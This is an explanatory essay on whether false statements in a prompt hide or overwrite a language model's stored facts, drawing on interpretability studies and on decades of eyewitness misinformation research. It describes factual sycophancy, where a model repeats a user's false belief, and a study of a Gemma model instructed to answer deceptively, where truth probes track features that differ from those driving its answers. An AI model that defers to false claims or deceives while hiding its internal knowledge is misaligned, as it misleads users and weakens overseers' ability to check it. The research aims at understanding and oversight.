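# Whether misleading context hides or overwrites what a language model knows

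## What "hidden" and "overwritten" mean inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. When it answers a factual question, it can draw on two kinds of information. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) without help from the prompt. Its context is everything it reads before it answers, including the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results. The two usually agree, but sometimes they conflict, and the model may then answer from the one that is false.

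A model asked for the capital of Australia answers Canberra. If the user first says they believe the capital is Sydney, the model may well answer Sydney. Researchers call this factual sycophancy when the false belief is the user's own, but a false sentence in a document can have the same effect. The output alone doesn't show whether the model worked out Canberra and then didn't use it, or never worked it out at all. Psychologists have long had a similar argument about the misinformation effect, in which witnesses report an event less accurately after hearing false details about it.

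If a misled model still holds the right answer internally, an overseer who can read its internal state might recover that answer even when the output is wrong. This is the hope behind research on eliciting latent knowledge (information that a model holds or computes but does not state). If the right answer is gone, the overseer has to control what goes into the model's context instead.

### What a prompt can and cannot change

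The weights stay fixed while a model answers, so a false sentence in the prompt changes only the activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes as it processes a text, and the cache that keeps some of those numbers for the rest of the session. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, makes the same distinction between activations and caches, which usually serve as short-term memory, and edits to the weights, which can outlast the session. The stored fact is therefore unchanged, and the same model answers Canberra again in a new conversation without the claim about Sydney. "Overwritten" can only describe a change within one run, unless a developer later trains the model on that conversation.

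Language models don't always repeat a false statement from the prompt. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested the capital-city case on a large scale with GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models. The study paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries, which gave 62,992 prompts, each stating a false capital and then asking for the capital. The more often a country's name appeared in the training text, the more often the model gave the capital it had memorised. Larger models (up to 2.8 billion parameters) also did this more than smaller ones. These models are now very old, but the result is evidence against the idea that a prompt simply replaces a fact.

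### One run through the network

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and the model predicts the next token. The whole computation, from input to prediction, is called a forward pass. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 entries and the stack has 48 layers.

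Two kinds of component do the work in each layer. Attention heads move information between positions: a head working at the last token can look back at "Australia" and copy something from there. The other component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe how one can view it as a memory, in which certain patterns in the incoming vector trigger the addition of stored content. Both components add their results to the vector that came in:

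new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Every layer reads from and adds to this running vector, called the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, a later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding something that cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts these scores into probabilities.

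*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how answers like "Canberra" get from the weights into that vector in GPT-2 and a somewhat larger model, GPT-J, and found three steps. First, early MLPs enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many associations; for "Roman Republic", the enriched vector pointed to words such as Rome, Augustus and Caesar. Next, information about the relation ("capital of") travels to the last position of the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to pull the matching attribute out of the enriched subject. As a test, Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, which lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. They observed heads extracting the attribute in about 70% of predictions.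 Capitals fit this pattern too. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head in the smallest GPT-2 that carries the country's name to the last position and whose own weights turn some countries into their capitals.

A false statement in the prompt adds a competing route to an answer, because attention heads can also copy "Sydney" straight from the text. Yu and colleagues looked for heads that favoured either the memorised answer or the one in the prompt. Among the 384 heads of one Pythia model, they found one that pushed towards the memorised capital. Multiplying its contribution by −0.7, which reversed and shrank it, raised the rate of false, in-context answers to 88%. The division between memory heads and context heads is probably less clean than this result suggests. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that later work found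 the two kinds of head can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so intervening on a single head may not steer a model reliably.

### How researchers look inside

The logit lens applies the model's final step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which shows the word the model would output if it stopped there. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), and warned that it shows only part of what is going on. In one example from the post, GPT-2 correctly repeats the word "plasma" from earlier in a passage, but at the place where the repetition is due, the lens shows the word only in the very last layers. Before those layers, the model held the information somewhere the lens did not reveal it.

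A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. To train a probe for truth, they run the model on statements they know to be true or false, record the activations, and fit a weighted sum that is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The weights define a truth direction, which is the direction in activation space along which the probe separates true from false.

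The usual score for such a detector is the AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, ten true and ten false statements make a hundred true–false pairs. If the true statement gets the higher score in 90 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below that means the detector tends to score false statements above true ones.

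Lenses and probes only read a model's activations, so researchers change the activations to learn what causes its answers. Ablation removes a component's activity, for instance by setting it to zero, and activation patching replaces it with the component's activity from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving some activations, inserting them into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checking whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. In the Canberra case, researchers would save activations from the bare question and insert them into the misled run. If a patch brings Canberra back, those activations are sufficient to restore the answer. Patching in the other direction, from the misled run into the clean one, tests which activations are necessary. The two tests can give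 different results, partly because some networks contain backup heads that take over when another head fails. For the same reason, finding no effect from ablating a component is weaker evidence than it seems that the component plays no role.

### Four things that can happen to Canberra

With these tools one can say what an observer would see in each case when the model outputs Sydney.

- Override: an observer can decode the right answer inside the model while the model outputs the wrong one. Canberra is still readable in the late layers, but Sydney gets the higher final score.
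- Blocked retrieval: the right answer never comes up from the weights during that run. No layer shows a trace of Canberra, although it appears as soon as one removes the false claim.
- Erasure: an observer can decode the right answer at an earlier layer and no longer at a later one. Canberra comes up, something cancels it, and even a probe trained on the late layers finds nothing.
- Relabelling: the model's internal marker of truth moves from the true statement to the false one. Both cities may be perfectly readable, but a truth probe now scores "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as true and the statement about Canberra as false. Across many such statements the AUROC drops below 0.5.

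These are idealised, and a real network could do a bit of each. But researchers have seen something like all of them.

There is causal evidence for blocked retrieval. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models that handle both text and images a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, then asked about it. In three of the models, they stopped the entity's name from attending to the false statement, and the answers moved sharply back towards the memorised fact. When they then reset the MLPs at the name's position to their values from the ordinary misled run, most of that shift vanished. So the false statement had worked largely by damping the MLPs that retrieve the fact. Tests with pictures support this. A model takes longer to recognise an artwork from an image than from its title, and the damping comes too late. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the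 memorised artist in 4% of cases when it read the title and in 52% when it saw the picture. The measure here is the margin between two answers, though, so it shows that retrieval weakened, not that it stopped.

Published papers use these terms more loosely than the list above does. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens on models that had read a user's wrong opinion about a multiple-choice question. Despite its title, the paper reports that the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer", which sounds more like blocked retrieval than override.

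Override and erasure are hard to tell apart with the logit lens alone. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) studied the reverse of the Canberra case, where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. In 282 of 500 conflicts, the right answer ranked first at some layer and then lost its place, and in 128 of those it stayed first until the last layer. An answer that fell only to second place can still be found in the ranking, which would make this an override, even though losing first place looks like erasure.

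As for relabelling, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a truth direction on everyday yes/no questions and then replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3, an open model from Google. By the end of a conversation about whether the model is conscious, the factual answers to questions on that topic lay on the non-factual side of the direction. The direction still separated answers to unrelated science questions roughly as before. The model's marker of truth may have moved, or the fitted direction may have stopped measuring truth in that setting. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, give some reason to suspect the second explanation. They computed truth directions with and without added context in four models. The two directions never pointed exactly the same way, and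 they differed more when the context contradicted the model's parametric knowledge.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse with this one

Why a model follows the context is a separate question from what happens to the right answer. A model might go along with the user out of something like deference, or it might treat the claim as evidence and revise its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to separate the two in four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They held a false claim fixed and varied its source, and apparently credible sources moved the models far more than the user's own belief did. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference. Both results favour the second explanation, though not completely, since an unsupported claim still carried more weight from the user than from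 a neutral third party. Wang and colleagues had found that a user's stated expertise hardly mattered, but they tested smaller and older models. Neither explanation settles what happens to "Canberra", because a model could retrieve it and then override it either out of deference or after weighing its own memory against the user's word.

The other confusion is between information that an observer can decode and information that the model uses. Ferrando and colleagues point out that an accurate probe shows only a correlation. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

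In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of a Gemma 2 model instructed to answer deceptively into thousands of features. They compared the features that a truth probe relies on with those that the model's True/False answer is sensitive to, and found that only about 12% of the top features were the same. Removing shared features flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Most flips went from True to False regardless of the facts, so the shared features affect the answer without making it more honest.

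A model can also use information that a probe can barely decode. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that drove the output although a probe could barely read the count from them. This matters for two of the four outcomes, blocked retrieval and erasure, because both are inferred from a failure to decode something. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists among the field's common assumptions that a probe's poor performance means the information is absent. But when a probe fails to decode Canberra, the information may be elsewhere in the network or in a form that the probe can't read. With an override, the Canberra that a probe does decode may be a trace that nothing later in the network uses, and only an intervention can show that the network uses it.

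## Experiments on witnesses: does false information damage the memory?

Psychologists who study witnesses must infer what people still remember from what they report, because they can't decode a memory or patch it in from another run. Their debate about the misinformation effect therefore became largely a debate about tests, and whether only a damaged memory can produce a given wrong answer or someone with an intact memory might give it too.

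The research began with leading questions. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Elizabeth Loftus and her student John Palmer showed people films of car accidents in the early 1970s. People gave higher speeds when asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other than when the question said "hit". In a second study, people who had heard "smashed" were more likely to report a week later that they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none. Loftus and Palmer suggested that information from the film and the question had merged into one altered memory.

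### The stop sign and the yield sign

The dispute itself starts with *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978). Students watched 30 colour slides in which a red Datsun stops at a corner, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the corner and half saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign (or, in the other version, the yield sign). This question named the wrong sign for about half the students. After spending 20 minutes on an unrelated story, they looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before. This choice between the true detail and the suggested one is called the original test.

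Students whose question had named the right sign chose correctly 75% of the time, compared with 41% for those whose question had named the wrong one. The question had just repeated the right answer to the first group, so 75% isn't a neutral baseline. A smaller experiment in the same paper added a group whose question mentioned no sign. With 30 students in each group, 70% were correct after the right sign, 63% after no sign and 43% after the wrong one. Another experiment used new slides, with details such as a pair of skis leaning against a tree, and a written description that sometimes replaced the skis with a shovel. Accuracy was 70.8% for details that the description did not change and 55.3% for those it got wrong.

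Loftus and her co-authors also tried to rule out two mundane explanations. One was that students remembered the right sign but were playing along with the experimenter. After the smaller experiment, the researchers explained its purpose and asked each student which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen wrongly, only two said that they had seen one sign and read about the other. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because students had to remember the wording of the questionnaire as well as the sign. Even among misled students who had picked the right sign, only 31% answered both questions correctly.

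The other possibility was that students had never noticed the sign. Another 90 students saw the slides and then filled in a sketch of the scene from memory. When the sketch included a car near the junction, 60% of those who had seen a stop sign and 52% of those who had seen a yield sign drew or named the sign they saw. At least half had evidently noticed the sign, but the rest may not have.

The largest experiment, with 648 students, varied when the misleading question was asked. When it came right after the slides, 46% chose correctly on a test between 20 minutes and a week later, compared with 31.5% when it came just before the test. Loftus and her co-authors presumed that a weaker memory is easier to alter. But students who read nothing about a sign had fallen to chance after two days, so many of those who read about the false sign late may have had no memory left to alter.

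Loftus and colleagues concluded that people integrate the false detail into their memory of the event. They wrote that they could not tell from their data whether the new information had altered the original memory or whether both were stored and competed. Psychologists later used "memory impairment" to mean that the true detail has become harder to remember, whether because its trace has changed or because the person can no longer retrieve it.

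### How people can be misled without forgetting anything

In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the original test can't demonstrate impairment of either kind. They started from the fact that people remember such details badly even when nobody misleads them. Control subjects typically get about 70% right on a test where guessing alone would give 50%, so a large share of them must be guessing.

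Suppose the slides showed a hammer and a later text mentioned a screwdriver. Control subjects who don't remember the hammer have to guess, and half of them guess right. Some misled subjects also don't remember the hammer, for reasons unconnected with the text. They have just read about a screwdriver and have no reason to doubt it, so many of them choose it and get the answer wrong. This lowers the misled group's score even though the text didn't make anyone forget anything. Robert Belli, a psychologist who later ran many of these experiments, called this misinformation acceptance. It is a form of response bias, in which something other than memory makes people more likely to choose one of the options.

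A second group of people may remember both tools and still answer "screwdriver", because they trust the experimenter's text more than their own memory. The experimenters sometimes encouraged this trust. In one version, they told students that a professor had written the text after watching the slides very carefully.

A made-up example shows how much response bias can lower scores without any damage to memory. In a control group of 100 subjects, 40 remember the hammer and the other 60 guess, 30 of them correctly, so the group scores 70%. A misled group of 100 has exactly the same memories, so 40 again remember the hammer and answer correctly. Of the 60 who have forgotten, half adopt the screwdriver and are all wrong, while the other 30 guess and get 15 right. The misled group scores 55%, 15 points below the control group.

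These figures are almost the same as the 70.8% and 55.3% in the experiment with the skis and the shovel. If all 60 people who forgot the true detail adopted the false one, the score would drop to 40%, close to the 41% for the traffic signs. Response bias can also produce a score below chance, so such a score doesn't prove that the false detail has replaced the true one.

### The modified test

McCloskey and Zaragoza's solution was to leave the false detail out of the answer options. Their slides showed a maintenance man who comes to repair a chair in an office, steals $20 and a calculator, and hides the calculator under a tool in his toolbox. People who had seen a hammer and read about a screwdriver now had to choose between a hammer and a wrench. This is the modified test. Someone who has forgotten the hammer and adopted the screwdriver can't choose the screwdriver, so they have to guess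 like everyone else who has forgotten. For the 100 misled subjects in the example, the two tests give different scores:

| Misled subjects | Number | Correct on the original test | Correct on the modified test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the hammer | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Forgot it and adopted the screwdriver | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Forgot it and guess | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 70 |

Control subjects score 70 on both tests. So if the misleading text has harmed no memories, misled subjects should do as well as controls on the modified test, and if it has, they should do worse.

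In a series of experiments, McCloskey and Zaragoza found the usual large effect on the original test but no difference between the groups on the modified test, using the same slides for both. Loftus, Donders and colleagues (1989) found the same pattern in 542 students in *Creating new memories that are quickly accessed and confidently held*. In their first experiment, accuracy on the original test was 68% for control details and 32% for misled ones. On the modified test it was 64% and 68%, which was not a significant difference. In the second experiment, accuracy was 74% and 43% on the original test, and 63% and 64% on the modified one.

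This rules out a very large loss of memory. Control accuracy of 64% implies that about 28 people in 100 remembered the detail and the rest guessed. If the misleading text had erased half of those memories, accuracy should have dropped to 57%.

The response-bias account can explain the original test only if almost everyone who had forgotten the detail read, retained and believed the false one. Controls scored 68%, which implies that about 36 in 100 remembered the detail and the rest guessed. If everyone who had forgotten it adopted the false detail, misled subjects should still have scored 36%, but they scored 32%. The gap is small enough to be noise, or it could come from a few people who trusted the text over their own memory.

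### What equal scores can hide

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that the modified test was too insensitive to detect a modest loss. One can see why from the arithmetic. If *r* is the share of people who remember the detail and the rest guess between two options, then

accuracy = *r* + (1 − *r*)/2 = (1 + *r*)/2

so only half of any fall in *r* reaches the score. Belli later estimated how much was lost in one of his own experiments. As Loftus and Hoffman (1989), in *Misinformation and Memory*, report it, he put the share of right answers that came from a real memory at 32.6% for controls and 26% for misled subjects. That is a loss of a fifth. If the share of people who remember fell by the same amount, accuracy on the modified test would go down by only 3.3 points. It would take something like 3,000 answers per condition to have a good chance of detecting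 that, and the first experiment by Loftus and Donders had about 300.

Letting people bet on their answers separates those who know from those who guess. They spread points over four options, perhaps 70 on the hammer and 10 on each of the others. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar cite a student thesis by William Benzing that repeated the modified test with this kind of betting. Misled subjects still did worse, but the effect was much smaller than on the original test. Loftus and her colleagues accepted that this supported part of McCloskey and Zaragoza's case, since much of the usual effect probably comes from people who never had the memory.

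They also pointed out that a choice between a hammer and a wrench can't reveal a memory that has become a mixture of the two. In an earlier experiment, Loftus had shown people a green car and told some of them that it was blue. When these people picked its colour from a wheel of 30 strips, some chose a bluish green. McCloskey and Zaragoza thought that such people might remember both colours and choose a compromise. The reply was that people hold to their blended answers with great conviction. That conviction is weak evidence of a blended memory, because misled witnesses are often just as sure of plain errors.

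Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, found another weakness in the modified test. A person can pass it without remembering the hammer if they are sure there was no wrench. So they asked about each option separately. They showed 72 students the same office theft, with a can of Coke, for example, among the objects. The students then read a text that mentioned either a 7-Up can (the misled group) or just a soft drink (the controls), and later marked statements about Coke, 7-Up and Sunkist as true or false. Controls recognised the Coke 65% of the time and misled subjects 43%. Of the misled subjects, 62% accepted the 7-Up. Both groups rejected the Sunkist 76% of the time, which would help explain why they had looked the same on the modified test.

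McCloskey and Zaragoza answered this too, arguing that someone who remembers only the 7-Up may assume there was only one can and infer that it wasn't Coke. Tversky and Tuchin thought this unlikely, since two cans would not be unusual in a cluttered office, and 19% of misled subjects did accept both drinks. People who reason that way should also reject Sunkist, but misled subjects rejected it no more often than controls did.

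The evidence on this point is mixed, however. Belli ran a similar study in which each person answered only one question about a given object, and misled subjects did reject the new item more often. Some of them may well have been reasoning from the false detail. But misled subjects also did worse on the true item, and Belli attributed part of that to interference with real memories.

### Slow answers and fast mistakes

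The experiments by Loftus and Donders also measured how long people took to answer. On the modified test, misled subjects were as accurate as controls but slower, whether their answers were right or wrong. The false detail clearly had some effect that didn't show up in the accuracy scores.

It is less clear what kind of mark the false information leaves. Loftus and colleagues offer two explanations for the delay. One is that people who remember only the screwdriver are puzzled to find it missing from the options and need a moment before guessing. The delay would then have nothing to do with the memory of the hammer. The other is that people remember both tools and one memory gets in the way of the other. Earlier work on general knowledge found a similar effect. After people had learned made-up facts about a famous person, such as that Napoleon came from India, they took longer to confirm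 true ones, such as that he was an emperor. They hadn't forgotten that he was an emperor, so access can slow down without any damage to what is stored.

On the original test, by contrast, misled subjects who chose the false detail did so with high confidence and about as quickly as people choose something they really saw. This counts against the idea that most of them remember both details and then decide to trust the text, since deliberating should take time. It doesn't rule out a minority who deliberate, because the average could hide their slow answers.

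### When impairment does appear

By the early 1990s, several experiments had found impairment even with the modified test. According to *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments* (Belli, Lindsay and colleagues, 1994), these experiments had used conspicuous details and delays of three to seven days between the event and the test, although other studies found no effect. With minor details and delays under half an hour, the modified test had generally shown no impairment.

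Belli and his colleagues suspected that the modified test can undo one kind of impairment. When asked about the tool, a misled person thinks of the screwdriver first, because they read about it recently and it was prominent in the text. If "screwdriver" is an acceptable answer, they stop there. If it isn't an option, they keep searching and may then recall the hammer. This would explain the slower responses. It would also mean that the modified test misses an impairment that does occur when the false answer is available.

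They therefore used a recall test that didn't make people choose between the text and their own memory. They told people that the text contained errors and asked them to write down every version of a detail they remembered, wherever it came from. In the first experiment, people recalled 47.2% of the control details and 36.8% of the details they had been misled about.

Guessing accounted for part of that gap. A control subject with nothing to write may guess "hammer", while a misled subject already has "screwdriver" to write and doesn't guess. To measure this, Belli and colleagues ran the experiment on 36 people who had seen the slides without the critical objects. Their guesses would have been right 7.8% of the time in the control condition and 2.8% in the misled one, which accounts for about half of the gap. But when the researchers dropped the two most guessable items (Coke and the hammer)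 and two that people rarely recalled, a difference remained, with 49.0% in the control condition and 36.5% in the misled one.

The control text might also have helped memory, since even a neutral mention of "a tool" could act as a reminder. So in the fourth experiment, the control text didn't mention the object at all. The 40 students who had seen the objects recalled 43% of them when the text didn't mention them and 27% when it described them wrongly. Another 24 students, who hadn't seen the objects, rarely guessed right, and did so about equally often in both conditions. The false text therefore reduced recall by more than a third, and guessing doesn't explain the drop.

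This is the best evidence in the dispute that misinformation can make a true detail harder to remember, but it does little to explain how. Belli and colleagues mention that the false detail might block access to the true one, but an earlier experiment designed to test blocking found no support for it. The memory trace itself might also degrade. Or people might not bother to report a faint memory of a hammer because it feels less convincing beside a clear memory of a screwdriver. The fourth experiment should have reduced this problem by encouraging people to write down even the slightest inkling.

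### Source confusion

A person may also remember both details but mix up where they came from. They remember the screwdriver but believe they saw it in the slides. Psychologists call this source confusion or source misattribution. It differs from trusting the text because the false detail feels like something the person witnessed.

Belli and colleagues looked for this in their second experiment by asking two questions about each object, one about the slides and one about the text. They had told the students very clearly beforehand that the text contained false details. Misled students reported the suggested detail 103 times, and in 33 of those cases they said they had seen it in the slides. Trust in the experimenter or a wish to please can't easily explain those 33 answers.

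People seem to mistake what they read for what they saw more often than the reverse. In the third experiment, people claimed to have both seen and read about 14% of the suggested details that they reported, but only 5% of the details that had really been in the slides. Belli and colleagues think this is because people picture a scene as they read about it, so the memory of reading resembles a memory of seeing. People don't usually imagine a text when they look at a picture.

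Source confusion alone doesn't lower scores on the modified test, because someone who remembers both the hammer and the screwdriver will still choose the hammer over a wrench. On the original test, the same person could choose either the hammer or the screwdriver. But finding source confusion doesn't reveal the state of the original memory. Loftus and Hoffman point out that a person who never noticed the hammer can also come to believe they saw a screwdriver, in which case there was no memory to damage. In someone who did notice the hammer, adding the screwdriver to the remembered scene may be what makes the hammer hard to recall.

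### What the experiments settled

The two sides moved closer together. In 1989 Loftus and Hoffman thanked McCloskey and Zaragoza for showing that people can reach the same wrong answer by different routes. They concluded that under typical conditions misinformation acceptance plays a major role, memory impairment some role, and pure guessing little or none. The mix depends on timing. If months pass before a witness hears the false detail, the witness has probably forgotten the true one and accepts what they hear. But if the memory is almost perfect, people notice the contradiction and the false detail has no effect.

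The misinformation effect is well established. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, puts its average size at 0.735 standard deviations, but suggests treating it as a family of related phenomena because results vary so much between studies. Warning people after they have read the false information makes the effect smaller, which suggests part of it comes from how people choose their answers.

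In the same analysis, the effect was larger in studies where the control group remembered more, which response bias alone would not predict. If misinformation only influenced people who had already forgotten, the effect should be smaller when more people remember. In the example above, raising the number who remember from 40 to 60 in 100 shrinks the loss from 15 points to 10. The correlation isn't conclusive, because the effect is calculated using the control group's score, and chance variation in that score would produce some correlation by itself.

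A recent replication gives tentative support to the view that misinformation impairs memory. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), including Loftus, repeated the 1978 timing experiment online, using a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the right traffic sign less often. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when participants had four options and could bet points, so a wish to go along with the experimenter can explain only part of it.

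Wiechert and colleagues then presented the misleading material before the original event, and the effect disappeared. It might have been expected to persist if both signs stay in memory and people report the false one because it is more active. The researchers take this to favour the view that the later information overwrites the earlier memory or blocks access to it, though they warn that the change of order could have produced the result for other reasons.

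A witness's failure to report the hammer still doesn't show whether the false information overwrote the memory or blocked access to it. In their 1985 reply, Loftus and colleagues doubted that anyone could ever rule out an intact but inaccessible memory. It is easier to show that a memory has survived, because one only has to recover it, and later work on retrieval inhibition and on misinformation effects that reverse with time tried to do that.

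## Suppressed memories and their recovery

People often fail to recall something they know and then remember it later. Recalling one thing can make similar things harder to recall, an effect psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. If reading about a screwdriver has a similar effect on a witness's memory of a hammer, the witness could fail to report the hammer even though it is still in memory.

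### Forgetting caused by remembering

*Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (Anderson, Bjork and Bjork, 1994) introduced the experiment that most later studies use. Thirty-six students studied 48 words, six from each of eight categories, in pairs such as Fruit–Orange. They then practised recalling half of the words from half of the categories, completing each word three times from its category and first two letters (Fruit–Or). After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, they took a surprise test in which they saw each category name and wrote down all the words they remembered from it.

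The students recalled 73.6% of the words they had practised and 48.4% of the words from categories they hadn't practised. In the categories they had practised, they recalled only 37.5% of the remaining words. Practising "orange" left them worse at recalling the other fruits than if they had practised no fruit.

One explanation is plain interference. The memory of "banana" is as strong as before, but "orange" is now stronger and gets in the way. In a simple version of this theory,

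chance of recalling banana = strength of Fruit–Banana / total strength of all links from Fruit

If six fruits start with equally strong links to the cue, each has a 1/6 chance of being recalled. If practice doubles the strength of three of those links, the chance for each of the other fruits falls to 1/9, even though their own links haven't changed.

The other explanation is retrieval inhibition, the lasting suppression of a stored memory that competes with one being recalled. When a student tries to recall "orange", "banana" comes to mind as well. Some process suppresses "banana" so that the student can recall "orange", and "banana" is still harder to recall 20 minutes later.

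The first experiment already hinted at inhibition. Some categories held typical members and others held less typical ones, such as hickory for trees. Recall of typical words fell from 56.0% to 40.3%, a relative loss of 28%, while recall of less typical words fell from 41.0% to 34.7%, a relative loss of 15%. The simple interference theory predicts that less typical words should lose at least as large a share. Inhibition can explain the difference, since less typical words are less likely to come to mind during practice and so need less suppression. However, a later replication attempt found that recall fell equally for both kinds of word.

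*A progress report on the inhibitory account of retrieval-induced forgetting* (Storm and Levy, 2012) describes a result that is harder to explain by interference. Some experimenters gave people impossible cues, such as the first two letters of a fruit that doesn't exist. People couldn't recall anything, so practice couldn't strengthen a particular fruit, yet they later forgot the other fruits as much as usual. Conversely, in most studies, reading "orange" again strengthens the memory of it about as much as recalling it does, but doesn't make people forget "banana".

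Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues (2014), in *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval*, combined 512 samples and found an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations. In the 17 samples where people reread words instead of recalling them, the effect was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. But not all the evidence favours inhibition. In seven samples, people saw "orange" and had to recall "fruit". This should strengthen the link between the two words without any need to suppress other fruits. The average effect was still 0.37, though results varied sharply between studies.

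### Asking with a fresh cue

Anderson and Spellman (1995), in *On the status of inhibitory mechanisms in cognition*, devised a more direct test. People studied "blood" as a red thing and "radish" as a food, and then practised recalling "blood" from the cue "red". Radishes are red too, so "radish" could come to mind during the practice and need suppressing. In the final test, people had to recall "radish" from the cue "food", which they hadn't used in the practice. If interference alone causes the forgetting, they should recall "radish" as easily as before, because they didn't study "blood" as a food. If the memory of "radish" itself is suppressed, they should find it harder to recall from any cue.

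Anderson and Spellman found that practising "blood" made people worse at recalling "radish" from the cue "food". Several other groups have found the same kind of forgetting, but some have not. Researchers also disagree about how fresh the cue is, because someone who sees "food" may silently recall the list of red things and think of "blood" again. In one experiment, the forgetting appeared only among people who had noticed the connection between the test and the earlier lists. Storm and Levy doubt that this habit explains most of the results, because later experiments designed to detect silent cueing found little sign of it. Thinking of an extra cue might also help people recall "radish".

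Across 67 samples with fresh cues, Murayama and colleagues found an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, less than half the overall average. Some of the usual effect also comes from answer order, because people tend to recall practised words first, which interferes with recalling the rest. The average loss was 10.9 percentage points when the test allowed this and 4.5 when the experimenters controlled the order. Interference therefore probably causes a good part of the forgetting, and inhibition some of the remainder.

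The same mixed picture appears in experiments where people see a cue and deliberately try to keep the associated memory out of mind. The meta-analysis *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (2025) found good evidence that this makes people forget. When people did it by thinking of something else, they forgot more if the test used the original cue, but less if it used a fresh one. One would expect this if a substitute thought interferes only with the route from the original cue to the memory, while direct suppression affects the memory itself.

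Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) reported that retrieval-induced forgetting can last a week, but that it disappeared when people occasionally saw the unpractised items again during the practice phase. That recovery is only weak evidence that the old memories survived, because people could have learned the words again when they saw them.

### When recall makes a witness suggestible

If recalling some details of an event suppresses others, a partial interview could leave a witness open to suggestion about whatever the interviewer didn't ask about. Saunders and MacLeod (2002) tested this idea in *New evidence on the suggestibility of memory*. In experiments of this kind, people read about burglaries at two houses, practise recalling half of the items taken from one house, and later read false details. Saunders and MacLeod found that people were more likely to report false details about items that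 the practice had suppressed.

In their second study, retrieval-induced forgetting and the misinformation effect both appeared when people waited 24 hours between reading the story and practising, but neither appeared when the 24 hours fell between practice and the final test. MacLeod and Saunders (2005) again found misinformation effects only for inhibited items in a later experiment with 150 people, reported in *The Role of Inhibitory Control in the Production of Misinformation Effects*. Some of these items came from the burglary that people had practised. Others came from the second burglary but resembled items in the first, so inhibition could spread to them.

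These results link suppression to suggestibility, but they don't show that misinformation suppresses anything. The practice may have made an item hard to recall, and people may then have reported the false detail instead. That would be response bias, with the original memory suppressed rather than missing. Inhibition also can't be necessary for every misinformation effect, since the students in the stop-sign experiment were misled without any such practice. One difference may be the free-recall test that everyone in the 2002 experiments took before reading the false details, as Jason Chan and his colleagues point out. That test could have protected the memories that the practice didn't suppress.

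### Two memories in competition

A person can report a false memory instead of a true one even when the true one hasn't been suppressed or overwritten. Ayers and Reder (1998), in *A theoretical review of the misinformation effect*, propose a model in which both memories survive. It treats memory as a network of linked concepts. Seeing a stop sign at a corner links the sign to that scene. Reading about a yield sign there adds a second link and leaves the first in place. When a person is asked about the corner, activation spreads along both links in proportion to their strength, and the person tends to answer with the more active sign.

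In this model, people are aware of the active concept but not of the link that activated it. They have to infer why the yield sign seems familiar, and may wrongly conclude that they saw it. The model therefore accounts for source confusion as well as competition. It also predicts a small loss on the modified test, because the false detail still draws activation when it isn't among the options. A meta-analysis that Ayers and Reder cite found an average loss of 4.1% across 44 experiments with that test, although the effect was significant in only 14 of them.

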